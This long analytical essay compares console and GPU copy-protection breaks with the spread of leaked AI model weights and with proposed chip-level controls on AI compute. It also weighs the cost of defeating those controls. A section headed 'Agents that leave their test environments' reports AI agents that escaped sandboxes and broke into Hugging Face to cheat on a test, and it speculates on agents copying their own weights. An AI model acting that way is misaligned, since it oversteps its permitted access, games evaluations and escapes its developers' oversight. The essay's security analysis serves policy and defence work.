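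Nintendo then corrected the chip at the factory. Anyone who wants to break a corrected Switch, or one of the later models, has to fit an additional chip inside it. Since Nintendo eventually sold over 150 million Switches, most of them were outside the vulnerable class. Per-device keys would not have saved the early consoles, but a maker that keeps selling new hardware can leave a class break behind in the old hardware. (This is no comfort if the old hardware is good enough for whatever its owners want to do.)

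The copy protection on Microsoft's Xbox One, which came out in November 2013, lasted much longer. In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Tony Chen (2019) claimed that people had modified every earlier console to play pirated games, but that nobody had managed it with the Xbox One in nearly six years. Chen had worked on Xbox security since 2011, according to Microsoft's profile of him, so he was assessing his own work. He made the same claim about Sony's PlayStation 4, which was doubtful because hobbyists were already running pirated games on those with out-of-date software. The claim about the Xbox One stood for another six and a half years.

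In March 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen demonstrated a hardware attack on the Xbox One at a conference. Jacobs (2026), in *Hacker unveils exploit that cracks the "unbreakable" Xbox One*, calls it the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences. Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, quotes a press report that says Microsoft can't patch the flaw and that the attack lets people decrypt the games.

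Like the early Switch, the Xbox One has a shared flaw that can't be repaired. But the break has hardly spread, because each console needs difficult electrical work. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) reports that the break works only on the original model and describes it as impractical for widespread use. Wash's distinction explains the difference between the two consoles better than the distinction between global and per-device secrets. Both had a flaw common to millions of units, but the Xbox One required more work from each owner.

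The Xbox One's long resistance to hacking is weaker evidence of its quality than it looks. The blog post *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* (2026) says the console was at the bottom of hackers' priority lists during those years. Most of its games also came out on ordinary PCs, where they were much easier to pirate. But TweakTown describes numerous failed attempts over more than a decade. The design and the lack of interest probably both helped, and nobody has found a way to tell how much each contributed.

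Attackers' interest in a device can also change quickly. Barr says that efforts to break Sony's PlayStation 5 became "supercharged" after Sony announced that it would stop making discs for new games by 2028. By October 2026 people were posting that they had pirated thousands of games on hacked PlayStation 5s. A maker might make reasonable estimates of p and q for its current attackers and then do something that attracts far more of them.

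Wash's barrier can also weaken over time. The Xbox One's predecessor, the Xbox 360, had been broken years earlier by an attack that needed hardware work on each console. Rob (2026) reports in *How the Peer Pressure softmod broke the Xbox 360 after 20 years* that a developer called Grimdoomer released a persistent software break in October 2026. Hardly any publisher still depends on the console after twenty years, but the sequence is worrying for anyone who relies on the difficulty of hardware work, because a first break often lets people study the software inside. Jacobs expects the Xbox One break to open that console's software to study, and mentions speculation that somebody will turn the attack into a chip that automates the hard part.

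The Switch 2, which Nintendo released in June 2025, can by contrast be broken without hardware work, but Nintendo can act against the break. In October 2026 Sammy Hajhamid, a developer who calls himself pepsipu, published a software break made with a lot of help from OpenAI's programming assistant Codex. It had taken about sixteen months. mobiFlip's *Nintendo Switch 2* (2026) reports that users needed a program that cost about $25, and that the program soon disappeared from Nintendo's online shop. Existing copies still worked, but the removal made it much harder for new users to start using the break. The break also stops working each time the console restarts, and its first version couldn't run pirated games.

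A well-known PlayStation hacker congratulated Hajhamid but thought he had published too early. People who find a flaw that the maker can patch have a reason to keep it secret, because publishing it starts the repair. Such a flaw may therefore be available to everyone for a few weeks or to a few people for years. Makers have been dealing with flaws this way for decades, and Hawking (2026) calls it whack-a-mole in *The Jailbreak Floodgates Are Opening for Sony's Playstation*. If AI tools make flaws easier to find, q goes up for every device already in people's homes, though makers can use the same tools to check the next device before they sell it.

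### Nvidia's mining limiter

The devices described so far mostly protected copyrighted works. In 2021 Nvidia tried to restrict what customers could do with the computing power of its graphics cards. Miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many cards that PC gamers couldn't find any. Nvidia wanted to sell the miners a separate product, so it designed its new RTX 3060 card to detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed, while running everything else normally.

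Nvidia said that a secure handshake between the chip, the card's firmware and the driver (the software that lets a computer use the card) would prevent people from removing the limiter. The card went on sale in late February 2021. About three weeks later, Nvidia released a test version of the driver that switched the limiter off on many of the cards, because the company had left in code meant for internal development. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but miners had already copied it to other websites, and they had no need to install a newer one.

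This first limiter lasted less than a month. The leak came from the people who ran the system, as it had with the second-hand computer that held the television keys, and nobody outside the company had broken anything. Nvidia's remedy was much like Nintendo's. From May 2021 it sold revised RTX 3060s that the leaked driver did not unlock, and it put limiters in several faster cards. Cards it had already sold could still run without the limit.

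The second version lasted longer, but miners got around it in stages. By August 2021 one mining program could reach about 70 per cent of full speed on limited cards. In May 2022, about a year after the revised cards appeared, NiceHash, which runs a market for mining power, released software that restored full speed on nearly all of them. A rival program followed within days. Neither program required any work on the hardware, so a miner with a thousand cards could unlock them all by installing software.

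Nvidia's mining limiter was the same on every card of a given type, and the method of removing it was a file, which spread as easily as a song. The limiter therefore behaved like a global secret, even though the computing power it protected was physical and couldn't be copied. If each card had needed its own workaround, a miner who found one would have freed only his own card, and the limiter could probably have survived a few breaks.

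Miners also had a stronger incentive than console owners. Breaking a PlayStation saves its owner some money on games, which most people don't think is worth an evening's work. Unlocking a card nearly doubled its daily earnings for almost no effort, so nearly all miners had a reason to do it. When people own a restricted device to make money from it, a will be much higher than for consoles, and the maker can expect a class break to free most of the devices whose owners care about the restriction.

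The limiter slowed mining on the revised cards for the better part of a year, which may have helped people who wanted to play games. Its defeat mattered for only about four months, because Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022.

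## Whether an escaped AI model spreads like an escaped film

A model's weights are like the hit song in Wagner's example in that every copy is the same. A single leak therefore gives the recipient everything except the chips needed to run the model. The darknet argument should apply to leaked weights if it applies to AI at all.

### A file that nobody can recall

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can watch how customers use it, ban some of them, repair weak safeguards and withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute. People can then copy the file, pass it on, run it where nobody is watching and often remove the limits the developer trained into it. The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by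 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gave much the same reasons for treating open-weight models as a distinct problem, but also described their benefits for research and for people with few resources.

Meta's LLaMA was an early test. In February 2023 Meta announced four language models, the largest with 65 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and sent the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later someone posted a link to a copy on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but within weeks hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops, and a group at Stanford had retrained it to follow instructions for less than $600. All three assumptions of the 2002 paper held: many people had received the file, plenty of others wanted it, and they had fast connections.

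The leak also quickly became unimportant. Meta lost control of the first model after a week, and less than five months later, in July 2023, it let almost anyone download a better successor, Llama 2, for free.

Smaller companies have lost weights too. In October 2022 intruders stole image-generating models from NovelAI, and copies soon spread on file-sharing networks. In January 2024 an employee at a customer of the French developer Mistral put a language model online without permission. Mistral's chief executive said the copy had a watermark. Biddle and colleagues had wondered whether watermarks would deter leakers, and this one evidently didn't.

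By December 2026, no leading developer had publicly confirmed the theft of weights from a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). This is weak evidence that nobody has managed it, because a successful spy would keep quiet. Outsiders have got into developers' systems. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) describes how researchers at a security firm, Hacktron AI, reached OpenAI's private code during security testing. However, developers can guard weights separately from code.

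The darknet argument therefore applies to an open-weight model as soon as it is published. It applies to a closed model only once someone steals its weights, which few people hold.

### Four requirements out of five

A darknet needs ways to add, send, find and store works, and devices that can play them. Mistral Large 4 illustrates how far an AI model's weights meet these requirements. It has about 1,050 billion parameters, according to menow.fr's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Large 4*. Anyone has been able to download its weights since 29 October 2026 from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

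Mistral did the injection itself by releasing the model. Transmission is easy too. At one byte per parameter the file is about 1.05 terabytes, which takes 2.3 hours to download at one gigabit per second. At a tenth of that speed it takes about 23 hours, slightly less than a film took on a modem in 2002. The file fits on an ordinary hard drive, and people can find it with a search engine. A stolen model would be harder to find, since lawful sites would remove it, but the LLaMA leak suggests that people would still find it.

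The remaining requirement is a rendering device. Anybody who downloaded a film in 2002 already owned a computer that could play it, but almost nobody owns a computer that can run Mistral Large 4. A model needs all its weights in fast memory to run at a useful speed. Eight AI chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each provide 1,128 gigabytes. The weights fill 93 per cent of that, leaving 78 gigabytes for the model's working data.

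The model uses only about 52 billion of its parameters at each step. It has 128 specialised sub-networks, called experts, and uses four of them each time, plus one that is always active. This saves a lot of computation but little memory, because the next step may need different experts. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that every example in Mistral's documentation uses eight processors, though Mistral also offers a compressed version for newer chips. *Our latest work*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, puts the price of AI chips at tens of thousands of dollars each, so an eight-processor server costs several hundred thousand dollars.

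| | Size | Download time | Equipment to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film in 2002 | 0.7 GB | 28 hours by modem | A home computer |
| Model with 40 billion parameters, compressed | 22 GB | 3 minutes at 1 Gbit/s | One gaming graphics card |
| Mistral Large 4 at one byte per parameter | 1,050 GB | 2.3 hours at 1 Gbit/s | Eight AI chips |

Users don't have to own the chips, so this barrier is lower than the price of a server. They can rent a server by the hour or pay somebody else to run the model for them. Mistral charges $0.70 per million tokens (word fragments) that a customer sends to Large 4 and $2.10 per million that the model returns. A pirate with one suitable server could sell a stolen model's answers to many customers who have no special equipment.

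But that pirate would be running the kind of service that copyright holders found easiest to attack around 2000. A large server is conspicuous, uses a lot of electricity and usually sits in a data centre whose owner can be identified. Copies of the weights could be on a thousand hard drives, but an investigator would only have to look for the far fewer places able to run them at scale. Governments might also require data centre operators to ask customers what they are running, or require chips that block unlicensed work.

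### How fast the hardware barrier falls

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated how far the open models that fit on a single gaming card lagged behind the best models of any kind. The card was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500 and had 32 gigabytes of memory. Epoch calculated that it could hold a model of about 40 billion parameters if each parameter took up roughly half a byte. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the best open models below that size matched what the best models of any kind had scored 7.4 months earlier. The lag was 6.3 months on a general index of ability and 12.4 months on a ranking based on which answers people prefer.

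The real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI also assumed fairly short texts, and longer ones leave less memory for the model. And the estimate is more than a year old. Even so, a lag of about a year is much shorter than the time regulators usually need to write a rule.

This finding mostly reflects developers building smaller models that do as well as last year's large ones. It doesn't mean that an escaped frontier model will run on a gaming card a year later. Mistral Large 4 has about 26 times as many parameters as the card can hold. Compression and better cards help somewhat, but the model's parameter count stays the same.

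People who want to see *Toy Story* won't settle for another film of equal quality, so the only way they can see it without paying is to get a copy. But someone who wants help with a cyberattack can use any model that is capable enough. By the time an ordinary computer can run a model as capable as a stolen frontier model, its owner will probably be able to download an equally capable model legally.

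People who rent also benefit from rapidly falling costs. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming benchmarks fell by a factor of five to ten each year, partly because of cheaper chips, more efficient models and competition between sellers. If that continued, a job that costs $10,000 today would cost $1,000 to $2,000 in a year and $100 to $400 in two. The hardware requirement can therefore keep a dangerous capability away from people with little money for a year or two, but is very unlikely to do so for ten years.

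### The same capability without a leak

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the leading open model and found the last date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. This test was lenient, because an open model counted as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of simulations. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months.

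They gave two reasons why even this might be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more for public tests. And the leading closed developers don't always release their best models, so the true frontier may be further ahead.

Skill at cyberattacks matters more for safety than average benchmark performance, and open models' lag there is similar or slightly longer. AISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026. On short tasks it did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. On long simulated attacks against a corporate network it matched a model almost seven months old. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model for cyberattacks at its release, but judged it significantly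 weaker than the best closed American models. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind.

These estimates suggest a limit on what a closed developer can achieve by guarding its weights. Suppose a closed model reaches some dangerous capability in January. Even if nobody ever steals the weights, an open model with the same capability may appear between May and August. Perfect security would then delay the capability's spread by four to seven months compared with a theft in January. The delay could be longer if the developer has made an unusual leap, and AISI warned that its results don't predict how soon open models will match the jumps in cyber ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

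### Copying a model through its answers

Some of this catching up may involve copying. In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains its own model on them, all without access to the strong model's weights. The Stanford group that retrained LLaMA in 2023 used 52,000 examples that it had paid to generate with one of OpenAI's models, so it combined a leaked file with copied answers.

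Distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers, resembles pointing a camera at a screen. Encryption can't prevent either, because the studio has to show its customers the film and the AI company has to give its customers answers. But a set of answers captures less of a model than a good recording does of a film, because it contains only part of what the model can do. The copier also needs chips and skilled staff to train the new model.

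In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. It reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to Congress that month. Both companies compete with the firms they accused, and outsiders can't check the logs.

Nobody outside these firms knows how much distillation matters. In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, a strong model, senior American officials called distillation stealing. But Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* pointed out that we don't know how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation rather than its developers' ingenuity. If most of it did, the four-month lag partly reflects how fast competitors can copy, and closed developers could lengthen it by catching the copiers and cutting them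 off. If little of it did, cutting them off would hardly lengthen the lag.

A developer that keeps its model closed has a better chance of stopping distillation than a studio has of stopping someone from filming the screen. Copiers have to query the model for weeks or months, which gives the developer time to study its logs and close suspicious accounts. Closing an account, like revoking a disc player, protects only what the copier hasn't yet collected.

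### What an old copy is worth

An AI model loses its value much faster than a film, which can still attract viewers after twenty years. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that in late August 2026 OpenAI was still delaying the release of its Astra model. By 17 November Epoch AI had published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. A competitor who stole a frontier model that summer would have had a product that customers wanted for only a few months.

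The fall in commercial value doesn't make the stolen copy less capable. If a model can help someone make a weapon in 2026, the same file can do so in 2030. Its danger declines only if defences improve. In cybersecurity they often do, because software companies can use newer models to find and repair flaws that the old model could exploit. Defences against a biological weapon improve more slowly.

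Copyright losses add up over many people. If each pirate costs a studio $5, a thousand pirates cost it $5,000. Deterring nine tenths of them avoids nine tenths of the loss, but a catastrophe needs only one person who is able and willing to cause it.

Suppose each person who can run a dangerous model has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster with it in a given year, independently of the others. If a million people can run it, the chance of at least one disaster that year is about 63 per cent. If a thousand can, it is about 0.1 per cent. So the need for expensive hardware might provide a good deal of protection, even if the weights are everywhere and some people can still run them.

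But expensive hardware excludes hobbyists, students and lone fanatics, while intelligence services and rich criminal gangs can easily afford eight chips. If the thousand people who remain are a thousand times more dangerous than the average, the chance of a disaster is back at 63 per cent. Which group poses the greater risk depends on the harm. A state probably has less reason than a fanatic to release a disease that would kill its own people, but it may have more reason to attack a power grid.

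In cybersecurity, a single user can already do a lot with an open model. A report listed on Epoch AI's page in October found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Anyone who could pay that would have had a class break against every Firefox user until the update arrived.

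### Agents that leave their test environments

In 2026 people also began to talk about AI models escaping in another sense. *AISN #78*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), used the headline "Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic". The headline referred to AI agents, which are models with tools that let them act on computers, doing things outside the tests their developers had set up.

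In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of a closed research environment onto the internet and then broken into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them cheat on a test. According to Axios, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. In *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, Pardesi and Dey (2026) attribute the incidents at Anthropic and Meta to configuration errors that gave the models internet access.

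The agents did real damage in some of these cases, but the models were still running on their developers' servers. OpenAI could switch off its agents, which it couldn't do to a copy of the weights on somebody else's chips. The darknet argument is about copies, so these incidents are poor evidence for it, though they are strong evidence that developers have trouble containing their agents.

An agent able to read its developer's secrets might some day combine the two kinds of escape by copying its own weights to an outside machine. Like a human thief, it would have to move a very large file without anybody noticing, and it would need a server with enough chips at the other end.

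### Guarding the weights to gain time

The standard work on protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, published by the American research organisation RAND. It sorts attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, and describes a level of security meant to stop each. It identifies 38 distinct ways someone might get at the weights. It recommends, among other measures, keeping copies on a small number of closely controlled systems and giving fewer people access. Nevo and colleagues thought stopping the most capable states would take years of further work and help from governments.

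The advice to limit access to the weights undermines the first assumption of the darknet argument. A studio loses sales if fewer people hold its film, but an AI company sells its model's answers, so it can give very few people access to the weights.

Size helps the defender too, until the weights get out. In May 2025 Anthropic announced it was limiting the rate at which data could leave the systems that held its weights. Suppose no route out can carry more than 10 gigabytes a day. A thief would need 105 days to remove a model the size of Mistral Large 4, or about 52 after compressing it to half the size, which gives the company a fair chance to notice. A film, by contrast, fits on a disc that someone can carry out of a studio in a pocket. Anthropic said its measures were not meant to stop the most sophisticated attackers, such as well-resourced states.

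States may have the most to gain from stealing a model. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. A Chinese laboratory that stole the best American weights could close that gap in a day. It could then use the stolen model to help with its own research, so the gain might last even after the model was outdated.

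### Preparing for weights to spread

Other researchers expect dangerous capabilities to spread whatever developers do. In a 2023 paper, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue that as training becomes more efficient, more people can afford to build a model of a given ability, while the richest developers use the same improvements to build better ones. The richest developers will therefore usually discover a dangerous capability first, and others will reach it later. They suggest using the time in between to prepare defences.

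*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, argues that controlling which models people develop and use becomes harder as the number of developers grows, so societies should also reduce the harm that a given capability can do. It describes three ways to do this, which a hospital facing ransomware can illustrate. The police can make attacks riskier for criminals, so that fewer try. The hospital can repair its software and watch its network, so that fewer attempts succeed. It can also keep backups and practise working on paper, so that a successful attack does less harm.

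Open-weight models can help with the second of these. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company investigated the attack with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. This kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials from leaving its systems, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used the episode to argue for open weights, and more than 35 companies joined an alliance he led, as Financial Express' *OpenAI and Anthropic agents go rogue, Claude Opus 5 ups the game* reported. Huang had a commercial interest in the argument because Nvidia sells chips to people who run such models, but Hugging Face did benefit from using one.

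Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI objected to claims that such defences would fend off millions of attacks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he thinks the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital, for example, can't change its methods within a week, as a ransomware gang can.

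This disagreement is mostly about time, and the two policies, guarding weights and preparing defenses, are less opposed than they seem. Guarding weights delays the spread of a capability by some months, and if defenders use those months to prepare, fewer people are harmed. Without that preparation the delay only postpones the harm, and defenders get no head start if the weights leak on the first day.

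Publishing a model's weights may matter more than theft, because it ends the delay even when security is perfect. Yet American officials told developers in August 2026 that open-weight models would be exempt from the planned voluntary safety tests, as Pardesi and Dey report. The exemption would do little harm if every open model only repeated capabilities that testers had seen in a closed model six months earlier. But if an open developer reached a new capability first, the exemption would be a serious gap, because testers would discover the danger only after the weights could no longer be recalled.

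Half a year is enough for some defences, such as fixing a browser flaw, which the browser maker can repair and send out as an update in weeks. But replacing the old computers in a country's hospitals takes years, and so does building the capacity to make vaccines quickly. Defenders would have to start that work well before any model had the capability they feared.

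## Whether one broken AI chip defeats the controls on the others

An escaped model does nothing until somebody runs it, so a safety regime could build its controls into the chips instead of trying to contain the file. Somebody would eventually break one of these chips, but that would usually release much less than breaking one DVD player, which was enough to release a film to the world. The case for chip controls depends on this difference.

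### Three designs for the lock

The most ambitious proposal is in *Provably safe systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. They want powerful chips to run only programs that come with a mathematical proof of their own safety, which they call proof-carrying code. A person first writes a specification of exactly what the program must and must not do. Before running the program, the chip checks the proof that it meets the specification.

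Checking a proof is easy, even though finding one can be extremely hard. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker only 300 lines long that can verify proofs from almost any branch of mathematics. A chip could therefore accept a program and its proof from an untrusted AI, because a false proof would fail the check. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark called this approach "vericoding", in which a person writes the specification and an AI writes both the program and the proof.

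Provably compliant hardware, in their terms, is a device that provably meets a specification, such as a processor that can run only proof-carrying code. A provable contract is a set of conditions that secure hardware checks before it allows an action. This is supposed to make violations physically impossible, rather than just punishable in court like breaches of an ordinary contract. The hardware might require a proof, a regulator's signature or a token. If the tokens expire quickly, the issuer can shut down every chip that depends on them by no longer issuing them.

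*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a simpler design, in which the chip checks only whether it has a current licence. The design scatters thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block holds an allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation the block permits. When the allowance is zero, the block stops doing some small but essential job, such as adding numbers or directing data to the right part of the chip.

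To top up its allowance, a block generates a random number. The chip's owner sends the number to an authorising body, which signs it with a secret key and returns the result as a licence. The block checks the signature and raises the allowance. A licence won't work twice, because the block generates a new number for each request. Chips have to stop by default, since nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in a hidden building with no internet connection.

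The blocks would use a small share of a chip's transistors. Engineers have designed circuits that check such signatures with fewer than 9,000 logic gates, or about 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie rounds this up to 40,000 for a whole block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, which is 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, thinks this budget looks tight once designers add defences against physical attack. But blocks five times as large would still take up only 2.5 per cent of the transistors. Part of Ansari's objection concerns attackers who extract secret keys from the circuit, but Petrie's main block contains no secret keys, only the authorising body's public key, which can check signatures but not create them.

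*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes the third design, FlexHEG, which would seal each chip in an enclosure with a second processor. This guarantee processor would monitor everything going into and out of the chip. It could count the operations in a training run, confirm the chip's rough location or block work that needs a licence. If someone tampered with the enclosure, a separate system would erase the secret keys inside and could also permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The owner alone might be able to change the rules after sale, or a group of governments might share that power.

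FlexHEG concentrates the defence in one place, which Ansari notes makes it easier to harden physically but creates a single point of failure. An attacker facing Petrie's blocks has to disable most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits. If that means disabling 5,000 blocks, and each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of ruining the chip, the chance of disabling them all without ruining it is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7 per cent. The same arithmetic makes a secret shared by a million players almost certain to leak, but here it helps the defender.

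This calculation assumes that the blocks fail independently. A flaw shared by all of them would be a class break inside a single chip, so Petrie suggests mixing several kinds of block, including some that use no cryptography.

### One broken chip gives one chip's computing

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that hardware, unlike data and algorithms, is a physical thing that suppliers can withhold. Breaking the controls on one chip normally gives its owner that chip's computing power and nothing that anyone else can copy.

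One chip is very little compared with what the leading developers use. O'Gara and colleagues give more than 100,000 H100s as a typical number for training a frontier model. If a training run on 100,000 chips takes 90 days, a single chip would need almost 25,000 years to do the same work, and a thousand chips would need about 25 years. A regime that aims only to prevent unapproved training runs of this size could therefore still work even if many chips were broken.

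Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. A single server with eight chips can hold a model with about a trillion parameters, so someone who had stolen a model of that size would need to defeat the controls on only those eight. Chip controls are therefore much better at preventing a huge training run than at stopping a determined thief from using a stolen model.

If a chip also protects someone else's secret, breaking it exposes that secret as well as freeing the chip's computing power. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a developer could send an encrypted model to a foreign data centre, where only approved FlexHEG devices could decrypt it and users couldn't remove its safeguards. This might be useful, but all of those devices would hold the same model, so breaking one could release the weights to everybody. An enclosure that is secure enough to limit training might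 therefore be far too weak to protect a valuable model.

### What it costs to free a chip

The number of chips that people free will depend largely on the cost. Suppose finding a break costs F, people use it on N chips, and the work on each chip costs c. The cost per freed chip is

F/N + c.

Say F is $10 million and N is 10,000. If each chip needs $5,000 of work by hand, freeing a chip costs $6,000. If the break is a program that anyone can install, c is about zero and freeing a chip costs about $1,000. If N is a million, the cost per chip falls to about $10 with the program, but only to $5,010 by hand.

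Designers gain more by making a break hard to repeat than by making it hard to find. Doubling F, the cost of finding the break, adds $1,000 to the cost of breaking each of the 10,000 chips, while doubling c, the cost of repeating it on each chip, adds $5,000. Anyone who gets the method for free pays only c, however much the discovery cost. Once miners could download software that removed Nvidia's mining limiter, c was almost zero.

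Even $5,000 may be too low. If an AI chip costs $30,000, a break that adds $6,000 raises the price by 20 per cent, which a buyer with no lawful supply would probably pay. Petrie wants to stop a secret project with a budget of $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 chips. That project can spend $100,000 per chip. After buying the chips and finding the break, it has $69,000 left to unlock each one, so c would have to exceed $69,000 to stop it.

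The fuses in FlexHEG could raise the cost considerably. Suppose half of all attempts trigger them and destroy the chip. Freeing one chip then takes two attempts on average, so the attacker spends $10,000 on work and loses a $30,000 chip. With the $1,000 share of F, each freed chip costs $41,000, compared with $6,000 without the fuses.

Petrie's blocks could raise c by making each chip take longer to break. If an attacker needed ten minutes for each of 5,000 blocks, one chip would occupy a laboratory machine for about 35 days. Freeing 10,000 chips in a year would take about 950 machines. These numbers are invented, since nobody has built such a chip to test.

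### Commercial cheats, armed groups and states

Ansari sorts adversaries into three tiers. Companies that want to avoid licence fees or reporting rules will mostly look for flaws in the chip's software and licence checks, and existing security techniques can in principle deal with these attacks. Well-funded groups outside governments could also attack chips physically, but only selectively. States have specialised chip laboratories and could probably open and alter almost any particular chip.

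Ansari argues that these physical attacks don't scale, because working on thousands of chips one at a time would be economically implausible even for a very capable attacker. This is the strongest point in favour of chip controls, but Ansari gives no cost figures. At $69,000 per chip, breaking the controls on 10,000 chips would cost $690 million. A state that considered AI decisive for its security might pay that, since the largest data centres cost billions. The work on each chip can also get cheaper with practice. An early break of the Xbox 360 needed hardware work, but a later one needed only software.

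Ansari recommends tamper evidence instead of tamper-proofing when the adversary is a state. He compares this to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which check that countries are not diverting nuclear material. A chip doesn't have to withstand every attack if an attack leaves traces that inspectors can find later.

Inspection works well against large-scale cheating even if inspectors examine only a small sample. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips and secretly breaks 1,000 of them. If inspectors examine 500 chips at random, and every break leaves a visible trace, they have a 99.3 per cent chance of finding at least one broken chip. If the country breaks only ten, their chance is about 5 per cent. Such inspections would not protect a film, because a single broken player is enough to leak it. But they roughly suit a limit on large training runs, because the violations they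 are likely to miss are small.

But inspectors can examine only the chips they can reach, and a software break may leave no trace. Tamper evidence also does little against a government that no longer cares about being caught. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider tamper evidence sufficient for checking what chips have already done. For a promise about what chips will do in future, they want the enclosure to disable the chip before an attacker can get past the controls. Otherwise a country could sign a treaty, buy the chips, then leave the treaty and openly break the controls.

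### Keys that open every chip

Petrie's chips contain no secret in their main blocks, but the authorising body has a secret signing key. Anyone who steals it can issue unlimited licences for every chip that accepts it. The key is therefore a global secret, even though the computing power it controls is not. The thief needs no laboratory, and c is practically zero.

The authorising body's secret key is better protected than the one in a DVD player, because it doesn't sit in millions of homes. The body can keep it in a tamper-resistant device in a guarded building. Even so, one satellite television operator lost its master keys when it disposed of an old office computer that still held them.

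Petrie's main remedy is to require several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can issue a licence. Suppose five governments each hold a key, any three of them can approve a licence, and each key has a 1 per cent chance of theft in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least three is about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 100 for a single key. (If all five governments bought the same model of safe, the thefts would not be independent.)

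Requiring all five keys would make theft even less likely, but it would let any one government shut down everybody's chips by refusing to sign. Permanently losing a key by accident would have the same effect, because nobody could issue licences again. If each key had a 1 per cent chance of permanent loss in a year, the chance of losing at least one would be nearly 5 per cent. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, though each backup could also be stolen.

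Petrie also suggests using different signing keys for different batches of chips. If a regulator divided a million chips into 100 batches, one stolen key would free 10,000 chips instead of a million. That is still as many chips as Petrie set out to protect. Smaller batches would help, but the factory builds the public key into the circuit pattern, so each new key probably means changing part of it. The regulator also can't revoke a stolen key on chips it has already sold, so those chips would accept the thief's licences for as long as they worked.

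Some of Petrie's alternative blocks have their own secrets, so a thief with only the main signing key could not unlock them. But the authorising body needs a record of these secrets to issue licences, and someone who copied the whole record would have them all. Having different parties hold the record and the signing key would make it harder to steal both.

Academic researchers found in 2025 that someone who takes an attestation key from one machine can use it to vouch falsely for another. A broken chip therefore does contain something worth copying. Its owner could use the key to make a thousand uncontrolled chips look like a compliant one, or to get a developer's server to send them an encrypted model.

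If every chip has its own attestation key, a regulator that discovers a stolen key can revoke it without affecting honest owners. With good records, the regulator could detect heavy use of the key, because one chip would appear to do the work of a thousand or to be in two countries at once, but light use might go unnoticed for a long time. Revocation also can't recall a model that a developer has already sent to the wrong machine.

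### Flaws that every chip shares

Firmware, the low-level software stored on a device, is the quickest place to put a lock. Petrie and Aarne think firmware on existing chips might be able to require regular authorisation from a regulator without changing the hardware. But a flaw in that firmware would be a class break. Someone who found it might be able to write a program that unlocked every chip of that type, with a c close to zero.

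The usual remedy is an update. Petrie and colleagues propose that the guarantee processor stop the chip unless its owner regularly installs an update, perhaps every three months. Rollback protection prevents a chip from going back to an older version with known flaws. Nvidia's mining limiter had no effective equivalent, so miners could keep using the leaked driver that switched the limiter off.

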